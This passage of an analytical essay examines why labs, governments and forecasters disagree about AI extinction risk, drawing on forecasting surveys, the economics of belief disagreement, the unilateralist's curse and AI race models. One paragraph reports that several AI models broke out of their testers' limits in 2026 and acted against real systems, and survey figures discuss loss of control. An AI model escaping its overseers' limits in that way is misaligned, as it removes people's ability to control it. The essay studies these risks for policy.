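| Major powers go to war | 11.5% / 2% | 40% / 19% | 0.2% / 0.12% |
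| Superforecasters change their views on the risk | 30% / 5% | 28% / 17% | 1% / 0.02% |
| Technologies that could cause extinction are in prospect | 40% / 20% | 25% / 25% | 0.75% / 0.19% |
| The government requires tests before AI models are deployed | 80% / 10% | 21% / 21% | 0.1% / 0.1% |

(Each figure is a separate median, so a row does not describe any one person.)

The camps had different cruxes because they were unsure about different things. Most of the sceptics distrusted theoretical arguments and wanted to see AI do something dangerous, or to see a weapon that could kill everyone. The concerned group already expected powerful AI to find a way to kill everyone, so news about lethal technology did not change its median forecast. It was unsure whether researchers could make AI safe. A lab and a ministry that each commission the study they would find decisive may therefore fail to persuade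 each other.

A low estimate also limits how much a party can expect to learn. Its current estimate must equal the average of the estimates it might hold later, weighted by how likely it thinks each one is. The confident party, at 1%, can therefore give no more than a 5% chance to seeing evidence that would raise its estimate to 20%. Any single crux will look weak to that party in advance, even if the evidence later raises its estimate sharply.

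In July and August 2026, several AI models broke out of the limits their testers had set and acted against real computer systems. These incidents fell short of the finding described in the METR question, but they are the kind of real-world demonstration that the sceptics said would change their views. The 0.12% figure reflects what eleven people thought in May 2023, and a negotiator should not present it as the sceptical view today.

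As the last row of the table shows, the groups disagreed sharply about whether mandatory testing would come, but knowing the answer would not have changed either group's median. They may still have thought testing useful, because estimates of this kind reflect both a policy's effects and what its adoption would reveal about AI. A government might require testing because AI had become alarming, and this bad news could cancel out the benefit of the tests.

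### Whether a good record identifies the right side

A regulator could try to settle the disagreement by trusting whichever side has forecast better. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports scores for the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that had answers by mid-2025. Both groups had underestimated AI progress. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to the progress that occurred on four AI measures, and experts had given 24.6%. AI reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, an outcome to which superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3% and experts 8.6%.

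The two groups were almost equally accurate over all 38 questions, which also covered climate technology and weapons. Neither beat a simple rule that extended the current trend. The institute also found almost no correlation between people's accuracy on these questions and their beliefs about existential risk. This record therefore doesn't show that the superforecasters' low estimates of the risk were wrong, and a government can't use it to decide whether 20% or 1% is the better estimate.

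The lack of a correlation is not surprising, because the questions covered only about three years and many concerned slow-moving trends or unlikely events. More of the tournament's questions will have answers in 2030. The errors about AI weaken one sceptical argument that relied on dangerous AI being centuries away. They are weaker evidence about whether such an AI would want to harm people or be able to kill them all.

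### Estimates in 2026

The institute now runs a regular survey, the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), of AI scientists, industry leaders, policy researchers, economists, superforecasters and, for comparison, members of the public. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* reports the answers from April and May 2026. Panellists rated AI's likely importance by 2040 on a ten-point scale, where electricity is an 8 and agriculture a 9. Over nine months the experts' average rose from 7.86 to 8.06 and the superforecasters' from 7.50 to 7.89, so the gap between them halved. The median panellist in both groups saw an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that AI could do nearly all non-physical work as well as a top professional. Assuming that happens, experts expected it around 2050 and superforecasters around 2047.

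The next round, in May and June, asked about danger. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* gives the median expert's probability of a catastrophe that AI directly causes and that kills more than 10% of people within five years:

| Catastrophe by | If AI progress to 2030 is slow | If it is rapid |
|---|---|---|
| 2030 | 0.08% | 1% |
| 2050 | 1% | 5% |
| 2100 | 2% | 10% |

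In the slow scenario AI is a capable assistant, and in the rapid one it equals or surpasses the best humans at mental and physical tasks. Two people could accept every number in this table and still give estimates of 2% and 10%, because they expect different rates of progress. That would explain a fivefold difference, but not the full twentyfold difference between 1% and 20%.

Superforecasters no longer give lower risk estimates than experts on every question. The median superforecaster put the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by 2050 at 70%, compared with 62% for the median expert and 35% for the median member of the public. All of these answers predate the break-outs of July and August.

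An hour-long event can change newcomers' estimates of the risk, even though eight weeks of argument hardly changed those of committed opponents. In March 2026 Nate Soares, the president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, presented the case of his book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* at Harvard, and the physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him and raised counterarguments. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) compares the answers 89 people gave before and after. Their median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment, if companies went on largely unimpeded, rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band. Of the 15 people who had previously heard a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised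 them.

This pattern would fit if newcomers lack information and experts have already taken the arguments into account. It also fits social pressure, since people had just listened to the speaker when they answered again. The audience had chosen to attend, half of them already put the risk at about 50% or more, and the speaker was one of the two people who analysed the results. A rational listener should also allow for the likelihood that someone with a book of that title will argue for danger. A briefing will probably shift the views of ministers who are new to the subject, but that shift is poor evidence that the briefer is right.

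### What government officials believe

Few serving officials appear in any of these studies. The closest substitute is *AI and the Future of National Security* (Tkeshelashvili, Verma and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 111 American national security practitioners between April and July 2026. Of these, 87% worked or had worked for the US government, most often in the defence or state departments or the White House. The researchers recruited respondents through professional networks, so people who already considered AI important are probably overrepresented. The Future of Life Institute, which campaigns against the unrestricted development of superintelligent AI, supported the survey.

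These practitioners took the risks seriously. Their median probability that AI would operate outside human control within ten years was 33%. About a quarter of them gave at least a 10% chance to an AI-caused catastrophe that kills more than 10 million people before 2050, although a majority put the chance of extinction within 50 years below 1%. They also disagreed with one another as much as labs disagree with ministries. The middle half of their answers on loss of control ran from 15% to 75%.

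Tkeshelashvili and colleagues also asked how much catastrophic risk society should accept in return for the benefits of leading in AI. Of the 56 people who gave definite answers on both acceptable and actual risk, 61% put the actual risk at or above their own limit. That is about 34 people, or fewer than a third of the full sample, and nine of them chose the same range for both. The survey shows that concern exists inside the American security establishment, but it does not show what the president believes, and it includes nobody from outside the United States. None of these studies gives a comparable figure for China's government.

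### How wording moves the answers

The same people in the same survey gave 33% for loss of control and a much lower figure for mass death, so an official who quotes the first figure may agree completely with one who quotes the second. Definitions of "catastrophe" vary just as much. In MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, experts gave 18 of 24 risks a chance above 10% of catastrophic outcomes by 2030 if nobody took further precautions. They counted events such as a million deaths, $100 billion of damage or the collapse of democratic norms. LEAP's experts, who were asked about the death of a tenth of humanity, put the chance at 1% or less by the same year.

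The format of the answer can matter more than the definition. In 2023 the Forecasting Research Institute asked people for the chance of human extinction by 2100. When they answered in percentages, the median was 5%. When they answered in the form "1 in X" and saw the odds of familiar events, such as a lightning strike, beside the question, the median was 1 in 15 million. That is a 750,000-fold difference, much larger than the gap between any of the camps in this dispute. Many people use "5%" to mean "unlikely" rather than a precise figure. The format presumably affects ministers and chief executives more than it affects forecasters who work with small probabilities every day.

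The choice of average also matters. In a 2023 survey of AI researchers that Kestin and Soares cite, the median estimate of the chance of extinction or similar disempowerment was 5%, but the mean was 16.2% because a minority gave very high numbers. A campaigner and a lobbyist can therefore quote different but accurate figures from the same data. Some estimates also don't clearly define the event they cover. In September 2025 Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, gave a 25% chance that things would go "really, really badly", which could mean anything from mass unemployment to extinction.

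The written question that two parties agree on should therefore also specify the format of the answer, ideally both a percentage and odds. *Beyond Pdoom for AI Risk*, a brief from Georgetown University's research centre CSET, recommends also asking how strong the evidence is that the risk will occur and, separately, how strong the evidence is that it will not. The answers would distinguish a party with almost no evidence either way from one with plenty on both sides, even if both say 20%.

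### What it would mean for a disagreement to be honest

In *Are Disagreements Honest?* (2004), the economists Tyler Cowen and Robin Hanson start from Aumann's theorem and argue that people who disagree openly do so largely because each assumes that he reasons better than the other. Yet the same people object when others favour themselves in this way. Cowen and Hanson call this double standard dishonest, even when the person does not notice it.

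A lab fails this test if it believes that competition with China has distorted the government's judgement but never asks whether its own share price has distorted its own. A government fails it if it dismisses the lab's warnings as self-interested but treats its own interest in winning as irrelevant. The test depends on the disputed assumption that reasonable people share a prior, and it classes many sincere people as dishonest. Rule-writers will find it more useful to distinguish two ways in which interests can affect a stated number.

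A *strategic statement* is an estimate that the speaker does not believe, while a *motivated belief* is one that he holds sincerely but partly because of his interests. The psychologist Ziva Kunda concluded in 1990 that people tend to reach the conclusions they want if they can find respectable-looking reasons for them. Such reasons are easy to find for AI risk, which has no base rate and plenty of respectable arguments on each side. Engineers who own shares in AI labs have a reason to find the danger small, and safety researchers have a reason to find it large, because a large danger would make their work some of the most important in history.

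The adversarial collaboration helps separate these explanations. Participants were paid for their time whichever view they took, and the published report doesn't name them, yet the two medians were 20% and 0.12%. Strategic statements poorly explain that gap. Motivated belief remains possible, and the Forecasting Research Institute lists it among the factors that may explain the lack of convergence. The institute also found that one of the best cruxes for each camp was whether its own peers would change their minds. It thinks people would mostly treat their peers' change of mind as a sign of new information, but group loyalty would produce the same answers.

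### The capture charge and the race with China

*Regulatory capture* occurs when companies bend regulation to their own advantage. In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, accused Anthropic of a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". On this account, a lab exaggerates the danger so that governments adopt expensive rules that a rich company can afford but a start-up can't. In PBS News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026), experts and former government evaluators made a milder version of the accusation, saying they thought both companies were seeking public favour and trying to set the terms of their own safety rules.

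Some national security practitioners share the suspicion. In the survey by Tkeshelashvili and colleagues, several said officials rely on industry because they lack the expertise to check what it tells them, and one warned that companies could use this to put profit before the public interest. Others thought labs manipulate the definition of human-level AI to attract investors. These are complaints about hype, which could exaggerate either AI's risks or its benefits.

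A lab that warned of AI's risks to keep out competitors would favour rules with high fixed costs for everyone and resist rules that apply only to the largest developers. The labs' record is mixed. In 2024 California's legislature passed SB 1047, a bill that would have imposed safety duties on developers of the most expensive models. OpenAI opposed it, although its chief executive, Sam Altman, had asked the US Senate a year earlier to license powerful AI. Anthropic obtained amendments and then told the governor that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs, but he vetoed it. Neither company acted as if it wanted any regulation it could get, but Anthropic could have sought its amendments to improve the bill, to make it more comfortable for itself, or both.

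A lab can also be both sincere and self-interested, since a rule that reduces the risk may happen to hurt its rivals. If a lab would profit from a rule, that is a good reason to examine the rule's details, especially who pays and who decides whether a company has complied, but it does not show that the danger is imaginary.

Governments have equally obvious motives for misstating the risk. A president who wants to stay ahead of China in AI has reason to deny the danger, so his denial is weak evidence of what he believes. Officials who want large budgets for AI defence instead have reason to exaggerate what AI could do in an adversary's hands, and Tkeshelashvili and colleagues' respondents ranked misuse by adversaries as the top threat.

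### Actions as evidence of belief

How well an action reveals a belief depends on its likelihood ratio. Suppose a regulator gives even odds that a lab's stated 20% is sincere. It thinks that a sincere lab would hold back a profitable model with a probability of 30%, and an insincere one, hoping for good publicity, with a probability of 10%. If the lab holds the model back, the odds triple and the regulator's confidence rises to 75%. If the lab only signs a declaration, which the regulator expects from 90% of sincere labs and 80% of insincere ones, its confidence rises to 53%. (The figures are invented.)

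By this standard, the best-known statement of concern is weak evidence. In 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a sentence that called reducing the risk of extinction from AI a global priority, but they gave up little by signing it. An earlier statement by OpenAI's Sam Altman is stronger evidence, because he had no AI lab to promote when he made it. In February 2015, ten months before he helped found OpenAI, he wrote that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence. The timing makes it more likely that he meant it, though he may have changed his mind since.

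Anthropic voluntarily held back its Mythos model in 2026, and some LEAP forecasters took this as a sign that AI had reached a dangerous level of ability. Withholding a model means giving up revenue, so it is stronger evidence of sincere concern than signing a statement. But the company had released a successor, Mythos 5, by June, and a lab may also delay a model because it fears lawsuits or wants to advertise the model's power. Resigning before one's shares vest, as Jacob Coxon did, costs an individual even more, but it shows only what that person believes.

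The fact that labs keep building AI while warning about it is weak evidence of how large they think the risk is, because fear of a less careful rival could make a lab continue whether it puts the risk at 1% or 20%. Easy precautions are a better test, because a lab that believed its own warnings would take them even in a race. One concerned participant in the adversarial collaboration complained that leading labs were neglecting many straightforward safety measures. Where that is true, the neglect is much stronger evidence against a lab's stated belief than its decision to compete.

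Governments' actions need the same careful interpretation. On 12 June 2026 the US government suspended access by foreign nationals to two Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. It evidently considered the models powerful enough to be dangerous in the wrong hands. The order is almost no evidence about whether the government fears losing control of AI, because a government concerned only with its lead over China would have done the same. The policy of keeping AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons is more informative, because it implies that officials do not trust AI where a mistake would be irreversible. But that policy requires little sacrifice, and 96% of the practitioners surveyed supported it.

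Bets and other actions that risk a loss can expose a party that does not believe its own risk estimate, but they cannot detect a motivated belief, because the person who holds it will take that risk to act on it. For example, an executive who has talked himself into a 1% estimate will invest everything he has in building faster.

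## What finance shows about optimists setting the pace

How fast a confident executive can build depends on how much money investors and lenders provide. In many finance models where beliefs differ, the optimists' opinion counts most.

### Pessimists who can only stay out

Someone who thinks a share is overpriced can *sell it short*, which means borrowing the share, selling it, and buying it back later, at a profit if the price has fallen. The economist Edward Miller described in 1977 what happens when nobody can do this. Optimists buy the share, pessimists can only avoid owning it, and the price reflects the views of "only the most optimistic minority", as Bart and Masse put it in *Divergence of Opinion and Risk* (1981).

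Scheinkman and Xiong (2004), in *Heterogeneous Beliefs, Speculation and Trading in Financial Markets*, put Miller's argument into a formula. Investors' estimates of a share's value lie evenly between μ − κ and μ + κ, so κ measures how much they disagree. Let d be the discount they require for bearing the risk. If they can sell short, the price is μ − d. If they cannot, and κ is larger than d, the price is

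μ + κ − 2√(κd)

Suppose the average estimate is 50 and the discount is 5. With short selling, the price is 45 however much investors disagree. Without short selling, the price is about 56 if estimates run from 20 to 80 and about 68 if they run from 0 to 100, even though the average is still 50. At 68, only about a third of investors are willing to own the share.

In early 2000, during the internet boom, 3Com sold 5% of its subsidiary Palm, which made handheld organisers, to the public. Xiong (2013), in *Bubbles, Crises, and Heterogeneous Beliefs*, recounts that the market then valued 3Com's remaining 95% of Palm at over $23 billion more than the whole of 3Com. At least one of the two prices had to be wrong, but so few Palm shares were in circulation that pessimists struggled to borrow any to sell short. The anomaly disappeared over the following months as short selling grew.

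The evidence that disagreement raises prices in ordinary markets is less certain. Xiong considers it strong, citing a 2002 study in which shares that analysts disagreed about more later earned lower returns, as they would if optimists had overpaid. *Divergence of Opinion and Equity Returns* (Doukas, Kim and Pantzalis, 2006) found the opposite, using a measure meant to separate differences of opinion from the uncertainty that analysts share. Miller's effect is therefore most credible where short selling is nearly impossible, as it was with Palm.

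### Buying in order to resell

In Miller's model, the price never exceeds what the most optimistic investor thinks the share is worth. Harrison and Kreps (1978), in *Speculative Investor Behavior in a Stock Market with Heterogeneous Expectations*, showed that the price can exceed this limit when investors expect to trade again. They call investors' behaviour speculative if the right to resell a share leads investors to pay more for it than they would if they had to keep it forever.

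Suppose tomorrow's news is equally likely to be good or bad, and two groups of investors, A and B, react to it differently. Nobody can sell short, and each group has enough money to buy all the shares.

| | Value to group A | Value to group B | Price |
|---|---|---|---|
| After good news | 80 | 60 | 80 |
| After bad news | 20 | 40 | 40 |
| Today | 50 | 50 | 60 |

After good news, members of group A compete for the shares and bid the price up to 80. After bad news, members of group B do the same and bid it up to 40. Today's owner can therefore expect to sell a share for (80 + 40) / 2 = 60, although both groups think it is worth only 50 to keep. The extra 10 comes from being able to sell to people the seller considers mistaken. The two groups are equally optimistic today and agree on the chance of good news.

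Harrison and Kreps's own example is stranger, because the group that always values a share more highly does not always own it. The share pays a dividend of 0 or 1 each period. This group values it at 1.45 against the other group's 1.33 after a period without a dividend, and at 1.91 against 1.22 after a period with one. But the other group is more hopeful that dividends will soon resume after a bad period, so it buys then and plans to sell as soon as one arrives. The resulting prices are about 1.85 and 2.08, more than either group would pay if it had to keep the share.

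In Scheinkman and Xiong's 2003 model, the disagreement comes from overconfidence. Two groups see the same news, but each trusts a different source too much, so sometimes one is more optimistic and sometimes the other. Every buyer also acquires the right to resell, and the small gains expected from many resales add up to a large premium in the price. A tax on trading would reduce trading much more than it would reduce the premium, because owners would wait for a bigger difference of opinion before selling.

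High share prices affect the real economy when companies use them to raise money. Xiong cites evidence that companies invest more when analysts disagree more about their earnings. With Patrick Bolton and Scheinkman, he has shown why shareholders might want this extra investment even when it lowers a company's long-run value. If they expect to sell to someone more optimistic, they gain from tying managers' pay to the short-term share price, and managers then overinvest in whatever appeals to the next buyer.

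### What pessimists will lend

Optimists rarely have enough money to buy everything they consider underpriced, so they borrow, often from people who do not share their optimism. John Geanakoplos modelled how this affects prices. In Xiong's version of his model, an asset will pay 100 if two rounds of news are both good, 50 if only one is good, and 0 if neither is. Pessimists think each round has a 50% chance of being good and value the asset at 50. Optimists think the chance is 80% and value it at 80, but they have only 40 in cash for each unit.

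Pessimists will lend 25 against the asset, because that is what it would still be worth to them after one bad round. The optimists can therefore pay 40 + 25 = 65. If the first round is bad, they lose the asset to their lenders and have no money left to buy it back. The price falls by 62%, to 25, even though each group's own valuation has only halved. Geanakoplos (2010) calls such booms and collapses the leverage cycle. He found that buyers of $2.5 trillion of mortgage securities had put down about 6% of the price on average in 2006, and that this share had risen to over 80% by 2009.

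*Belief Disagreements and Collateral Constraints* (Simsek, 2012) shows that how much pessimists will lend also depends on what they are pessimistic about. The following example adapts one from the paper to a data centre that may turn out to be worth 40, 100 or 160. The two optimists expect the same value on average, but the first thinks failure is unlikely, while the second agrees with the lender about the chance of failure and thinks a great success is likely.

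| | Lender | Optimist about failure | Optimist about success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance that it is worth 40 | 33% | 13% | 33% |
| Chance that it is worth 100 | 33% | 43% | 3% |
| Chance that it is worth 160 | 33% | 43% | 63% |
| Expected value | 100 | 118 | 118 |
| Expected repayment on a loan that promises 100 | 80 | 92 | 80 |

If the data centre is worth only 40, the borrower defaults and the lender takes it. The lender expects to get back (40 + 100 + 100) / 3 = 80, so it will lend 80. The second optimist agrees that he will repay 80 on average, so the loan seems free to him. The first expects to repay 92, so the same loan seems to cost him 15% in interest.

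Now suppose each optimist has 30 of his own and the price is 110, so he would need to borrow 80. The optimist about success expects to repay 80 out of 118, which leaves him 38, a good return on 30. The optimist about failure expects to repay 92 out of 118, which leaves him 26, a loss. He would rather borrow only the 40 that is safe in every case, but then he has 70 in total and cannot buy the data centre at that price. The price therefore stays at 110 if all the optimists are optimistic about success, but falls to 100, the lender's valuation, if they are all optimistic about failure.

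Disagreement about failure restrains borrowing because the lender bears part of the loss and charges for that risk, but disagreement about success does not, since the lender gets the same 100 whether the data centre is worth 100 or 160. Simsek therefore corrects Miller for markets where buyers rely on debt. In these markets, more disagreement raises prices if it concerns good outcomes and lowers them if it concerns defaults. This still holds when pessimists can sell short, because they must borrow the asset from optimists, who worry that a short seller will default if the price rises sharply.

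### Who can slow a lab down

In AI, the equivalent of a high share price is a fast pace, with labs building more and releasing it sooner. An investor who doubts a privately owned lab can decline to fund it but cannot easily short its shares. So, as in Miller's model, the lab raises money from the investors who value it most, on terms that reflect their opinion.

A stock market listing makes short selling possible, and Anthropic was preparing for one when Jacob Coxon resigned in September 2026. Pessimists may still have to wait to sell short, because newly listed companies usually sell only a small part of their shares and bar insiders from selling theirs for some months. Xiong reports that many such bans at internet companies expired in early 2000, after which insiders sold, shares became easier to borrow and prices fell.

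Short selling is still much weaker than a veto. It can make a lab's next round of funding more expensive, but it cannot stop the lab from releasing a model it has already built. A government can stop a release, as the United States partly did with two Anthropic models in June 2026, and so can a lab's board or a supplier of chips or computing power that the lab cannot replace. A cautious lab that holds back its own model has no comparable power over its rivals' models, just as Miller's pessimists stay out of the market and leave others to set the price.

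Because investors can resell their shares, their investments are also a poor guide to what they believe. Someone who thinks a lab is overvalued may still buy its shares before a new model comes out, expecting to sell them afterwards to someone more impressed by the model. So a regulator should not conclude from a high valuation that the lab's investors believe its forecasts about profits or safety.

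Lenders ask narrower questions. In 2023 the data-centre company CoreWeave borrowed $2.3 billion with Nvidia chips as collateral. A lender in that position needs to know whether customers will pay and how fast the chips will lose value. By Simsek's reasoning, the lender's doubts about the chips will make the loan more expensive, but doubts about whether AI will transform the economy will not.

Borrowers can weaken this restraint by agreeing to cover some of the losses themselves. In October 2025 Meta arranged about $27 billion of funding for a data centre in Louisiana through a joint venture with the investment firm Blue Owl. Meta promised a payment, up to a limit, if it left and the site had lost too much value. Investors who doubt that data centres will keep their value can still fund this one if they trust Meta to pay.

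### Losses that investors do not bear

Cautious lenders would not restrain AI in the way Simsek describes if the risk they fear is that AI kills everyone. On an ordinary loan of 100, a lender who saw a 20% chance of losing everything would demand a promise of 125, because 80% of 125 is 100. He can insist on this because he could keep the 100 in cash instead. But if the 20% is the chance that AI kills everyone, the cash would be worth no more to him than the loan in that outcome, so he has no reason to charge extra for the risk, even if it terrifies him.

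Some catastrophes would leave most people alive and markets open, so lenders would care about repayment. But lenders, like shareholders, would price only their own losses, which might be a tiny part of the harm. Suppose investors can put 10 into a lab and receive 30 if there is no catastrophe and nothing if there is one. A catastrophe would cost everyone else 1,000. For simplicity, assume it can happen only if they invest.

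| | Confident investor (1%) | Cautious investor (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Expected receipts | 29.7 | 24 |
| Expected profit after paying 10 | 19.7 | 14 |
| Expected harm to others | 10 | 200 |
| Total | 9.7 | −186 |

Both investors make a profit on average, so both will fund the lab if they consider only their own money. Their disagreement about the risk would change the decision only if they had to pay for the harm to others. Replacing every confident investor with a cautious one, or making the lab's shares easy to sell short, would therefore do little to slow the lab. This is the most serious limit of the analogy with Miller's market, where the problem is that optimists set the price. Funding for AI might continue even if cautious investors' beliefs counted instead.

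The finance models differ from AI development in two other ways. Harrison and Kreps assume investors have no influence on the company, so a foolish purchase cannot reduce its dividends. Money invested in a lab, however, can change how dangerous AI becomes. Markets also tend to take money from people who are repeatedly wrong, though Scheinkman and Xiong describe a model in which moderately overoptimistic traders survive in the long run because they take bigger risks and earn higher returns. An AI catastrophe might not leave anyone time to learn from the first mistake.

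### Optimists who mean well

Even labs that counted every harm to others could move too fast. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, consider several people who all want what is best for everyone and can each take the same action alone. Each estimates the action's value, with some error, and takes it if the estimate is positive. A harmful action therefore happens if even one of them overestimates its value enough. Bostrom and colleagues call this the *unilateralist's curse*. It resembles the winner's curse at auctions, where the highest bidder has often overestimated the prize's value.

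Suppose that releasing a model would have a value of −1, and that each lab's estimate of that value has an independent, normally distributed error with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. A single lab then has a 16% chance of wrongly thinking the release worthwhile. The chance that at least one of N labs makes this mistake is 1 − 0.84ᴺ, which is 29% for two labs, about 50% for four and 58% for five. The risk grows with the number of labs even though none of them is biased or greedy and their estimates are correct on average.

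Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, who brought a dozen or two rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many others could have done the same. Austin thought a few rabbits could do little harm, but they became the country's most hated pest.

The calculation assumes that labs err independently. Labs hire from one another and read the same research, so their errors are probably related, and in the extreme case where they all make the same error, five labs are no more likely to release the model than one. Calling these differences "errors" also assumes that the labs share a prior. If a confident lab starts from a different prior, it will still be the one that acts, but a cautious lab cannot cite the number of competitors as proof that the confident one has miscalculated.

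A related effect distorts people's views of their own plans. *Rational Overoptimism (and Other Biases)* (Van den Steen, 2004) showed that people who choose the action they think most likely to succeed tend to choose one whose chances they overestimate. Suppose a lab compares four safety methods that each have a 50% chance of working, and each of its estimates is independently equally likely to be 40% or 60%. It picks a method with the highest estimate. There is a 15 in 16 chance that at least one estimate is 60%, so on average the lab gives its chosen method about a 59% chance.

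If a rival goes through the same process independently, the first lab will on average rate the rival's method at only 50%. Each lab comes to believe that its own approach is safer, even if neither is vain, and may conclude that it should build powerful AI first, which is one way beliefs can drive a race. Cautious parties can make the same mistake. A ministry that has chosen one of several plans for regulating AI has probably overrated that plan too.

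### Requiring consent

Requiring everyone's agreement before anyone acts would stop the most optimistic party from deciding too much, but it creates the opposite bias, because the most pessimistic party then decides. Bostrom and colleagues treat the two problems as mirror images and mention the UN Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can veto a resolution. The figures below come from applying their model to five labs and two projects, one with a value of −1 and the other +1.

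| Rule | Chance that the harmful project goes ahead | Chance that the useful project goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| Any lab may act alone | 58% | over 99.9% |
| A majority must agree | 3% | 97% |
| All five must agree | 0.01% | 42% |

A majority vote does well on both projects. Unanimity prevents almost all harmful projects but also blocks more than half of the useful ones. If harmful and useful projects are equally common and labs can tell them apart no better than in this example, unanimity beats a majority vote only when a harmful project does more than about 18 times as much damage as a useful one does good. That condition is easily met when the harm is extinction, but not in most decisions about releasing a model. A consent rule therefore makes more sense for a short list of irreversible steps than for everything a lab does.

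Labs can also correct for the curse without a vote. An experienced bidder at an auction bids less than his estimate because he knows he will win mainly when he has overestimated. In the same way, a lab can ask what the model's release is likely to be worth if every other lab has decided against it. Bostrom and colleagues calculate how cautious a lab should be when the true values of projects and the errors in labs' estimates both have a standard deviation of 1. With two labs, each should act only if its estimate is above 0.54, and with four, only if it is above 1. For this to work, a lab must know roughly how many others could act and trust them to apply the same standard. A lab that thinks its rivals are reckless will see little point in raising its own threshold. To reduce Van den Steen's effect, a lab should likewise lower its estimate for a method more if it chose it from a longer list.

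History seems to offer an argument against this restraint. Many people we now admire acted against the judgement of their peers, including Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers about the Vietnam War. Bostrom and colleagues concede that their principle might have done harm in the past, and a forum post, *The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, relies on that concession. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes better than the failures, and that a bias towards acting alone was useful in past societies because they suppressed dissent so strongly. This reply is plausible for AI, where investors reward labs for moving first. A mistaken decision about AI might also kill everyone, which Ellsberg's leak could not have done.

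Deciding who should have a vote is harder. Bostrom and colleagues note that some parties are unable to take an action only because they once judged it harmful and never developed the means. A vote among the labs that can build the most capable models would leave out everyone who declined to build them because of the risk, so even a fair majority would be biased towards optimism. Adding governments or the public would reduce that bias. A lab that intends to go ahead whatever the result would influence the others' decisions without accepting any limit on its own, and Bostrom and colleagues see a case for excluding it.

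## How different beliefs change an AI race

The unilateralist's curse can lead to a dangerous release even when every lab wants what is best for everyone. Most models of an AI race make the harsher assumption that each developer mainly wants to win. These models give different results on whether fear of a catastrophe slows the race. When the parties hold different beliefs about the risk, the more frightened one may move either more slowly or faster than its rival.

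### Races between parties that share their beliefs

*Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is the best-known early model of an AI race. Each team chooses how much speed to give up for safety, the fastest team wins, and the winner's level of safety determines the chance of disaster. Disaster tends to be more likely when there are more teams or more hostility between them, and it can also be more likely when teams know how far their rivals have got. In the model, all the teams agree on how likely disaster is at a given level of safety.

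In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) study firms racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do a wide range of cognitive work at least as well as people. Each firm divides scarce resources between speed, which raises its chance of being first, and safety, which lowers the chance of "doom" but delays AGI. When a fixed pool of resources is split among more firms, they spend more of it on speed, so AGI arrives sooner and is more dangerous.

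Beyond a critical market size, firms keep racing even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them. Dziuda explains that a catastrophe would hit a firm whether or not it took part, so it may as well take part and hope to win (quoted in UChicago Harris, 2026). Below that size, giving each firm more computing power can lower the risk, because some of the extra goes into safety. A government that restricts computing power could therefore make a race between a few labs more dangerous.

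The model also suggests why labs might ask for regulation while spending billions on AI, even if they aren't exaggerating the danger. Common rules can serve a lab's own interests by relieving the pressure to sacrifice safety to keep up. A firm also gains if it can convincingly commit to a slower pace, because its competitors respond by slowing down. A publicly funded project that puts safety first can have a similar effect on private firms.

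### Why a worse catastrophe may not slow anyone down

Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, works out when a developer would deploy AGI despite expecting to lose by it. Two developers can each deploy at a cost of I. The system is safe with probability π, and is then worth V. If it is unsafe, both developers lose D, whoever deployed it. The first to deploy is the leader, and the other, the follower, gets a share S of the prize. Their expected payoffs are

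leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

A developer prefers to lead when the first amount is larger than the second. Both contain the expected loss (1 − π)D, so it cancels, and the developer deploys once V exceeds the *preemption threshold*:

V_P = I / ((1 − 2S)π)

Suppose deployment costs 10, each side would lose 100 in a catastrophe, the system has a 90% chance of being safe, and the winner takes everything. The threshold is then 10 / 0.9, or about 11.1, and it would be the same if each side would lose 100,000 in a catastrophe.

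Deployment pays for itself only above a second level, the *survival threshold*, where the leader's payoff becomes positive:

V_S = (I + (1 − π)D) / ((1 − S)π)

Here that is 20 / 0.9, or 22.2. If AGI is worth 15, the leader expects to lose 6.5 and the follower expects to lose 10, so each developer would rather lead. Tan calls the range between the two thresholds the "suicide region". When the winner takes everything, its width is

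V_S − V_P = (1 − π)D / π

This is 11.1 in the example and grows in proportion to D. (Tan's Proposition 3 subtracts the thresholds in the opposite order, which reverses the sign, but its description of the region as expanding is correct.) A worse catastrophe therefore raises the value AGI must have before deploying it makes sense, but does not change when developers deploy. For a social planner, who counts both developers' losses, AGI must be worth at least 33.3.

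### Disagreeing about AI or about each other

So far both developers have shared the same π. Suppose they now disagree about how dangerous AI is, but each thinks the danger is the same whoever deploys it. The cautious developer puts the chance of a safe deployment at 80% and the confident developer at 99%. Their preemption thresholds are 12.5 and 10.1, so the confident developer moves first. The thresholds differ only slightly because the risk affects the decision only through the chance of ending up with a working system.

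A disagreement about whose AI is safer has a much larger effect. When the winner takes everything, Tan calculates the advantage of leading over following as

π_self × V − I + D(π_self − π_rival)

The last term is the *saviour premium*, the harm a developer expects to prevent by deploying before a rival it considers less safe. It lowers the preemption threshold to

(I − D(π_self − π_rival)) / π_self

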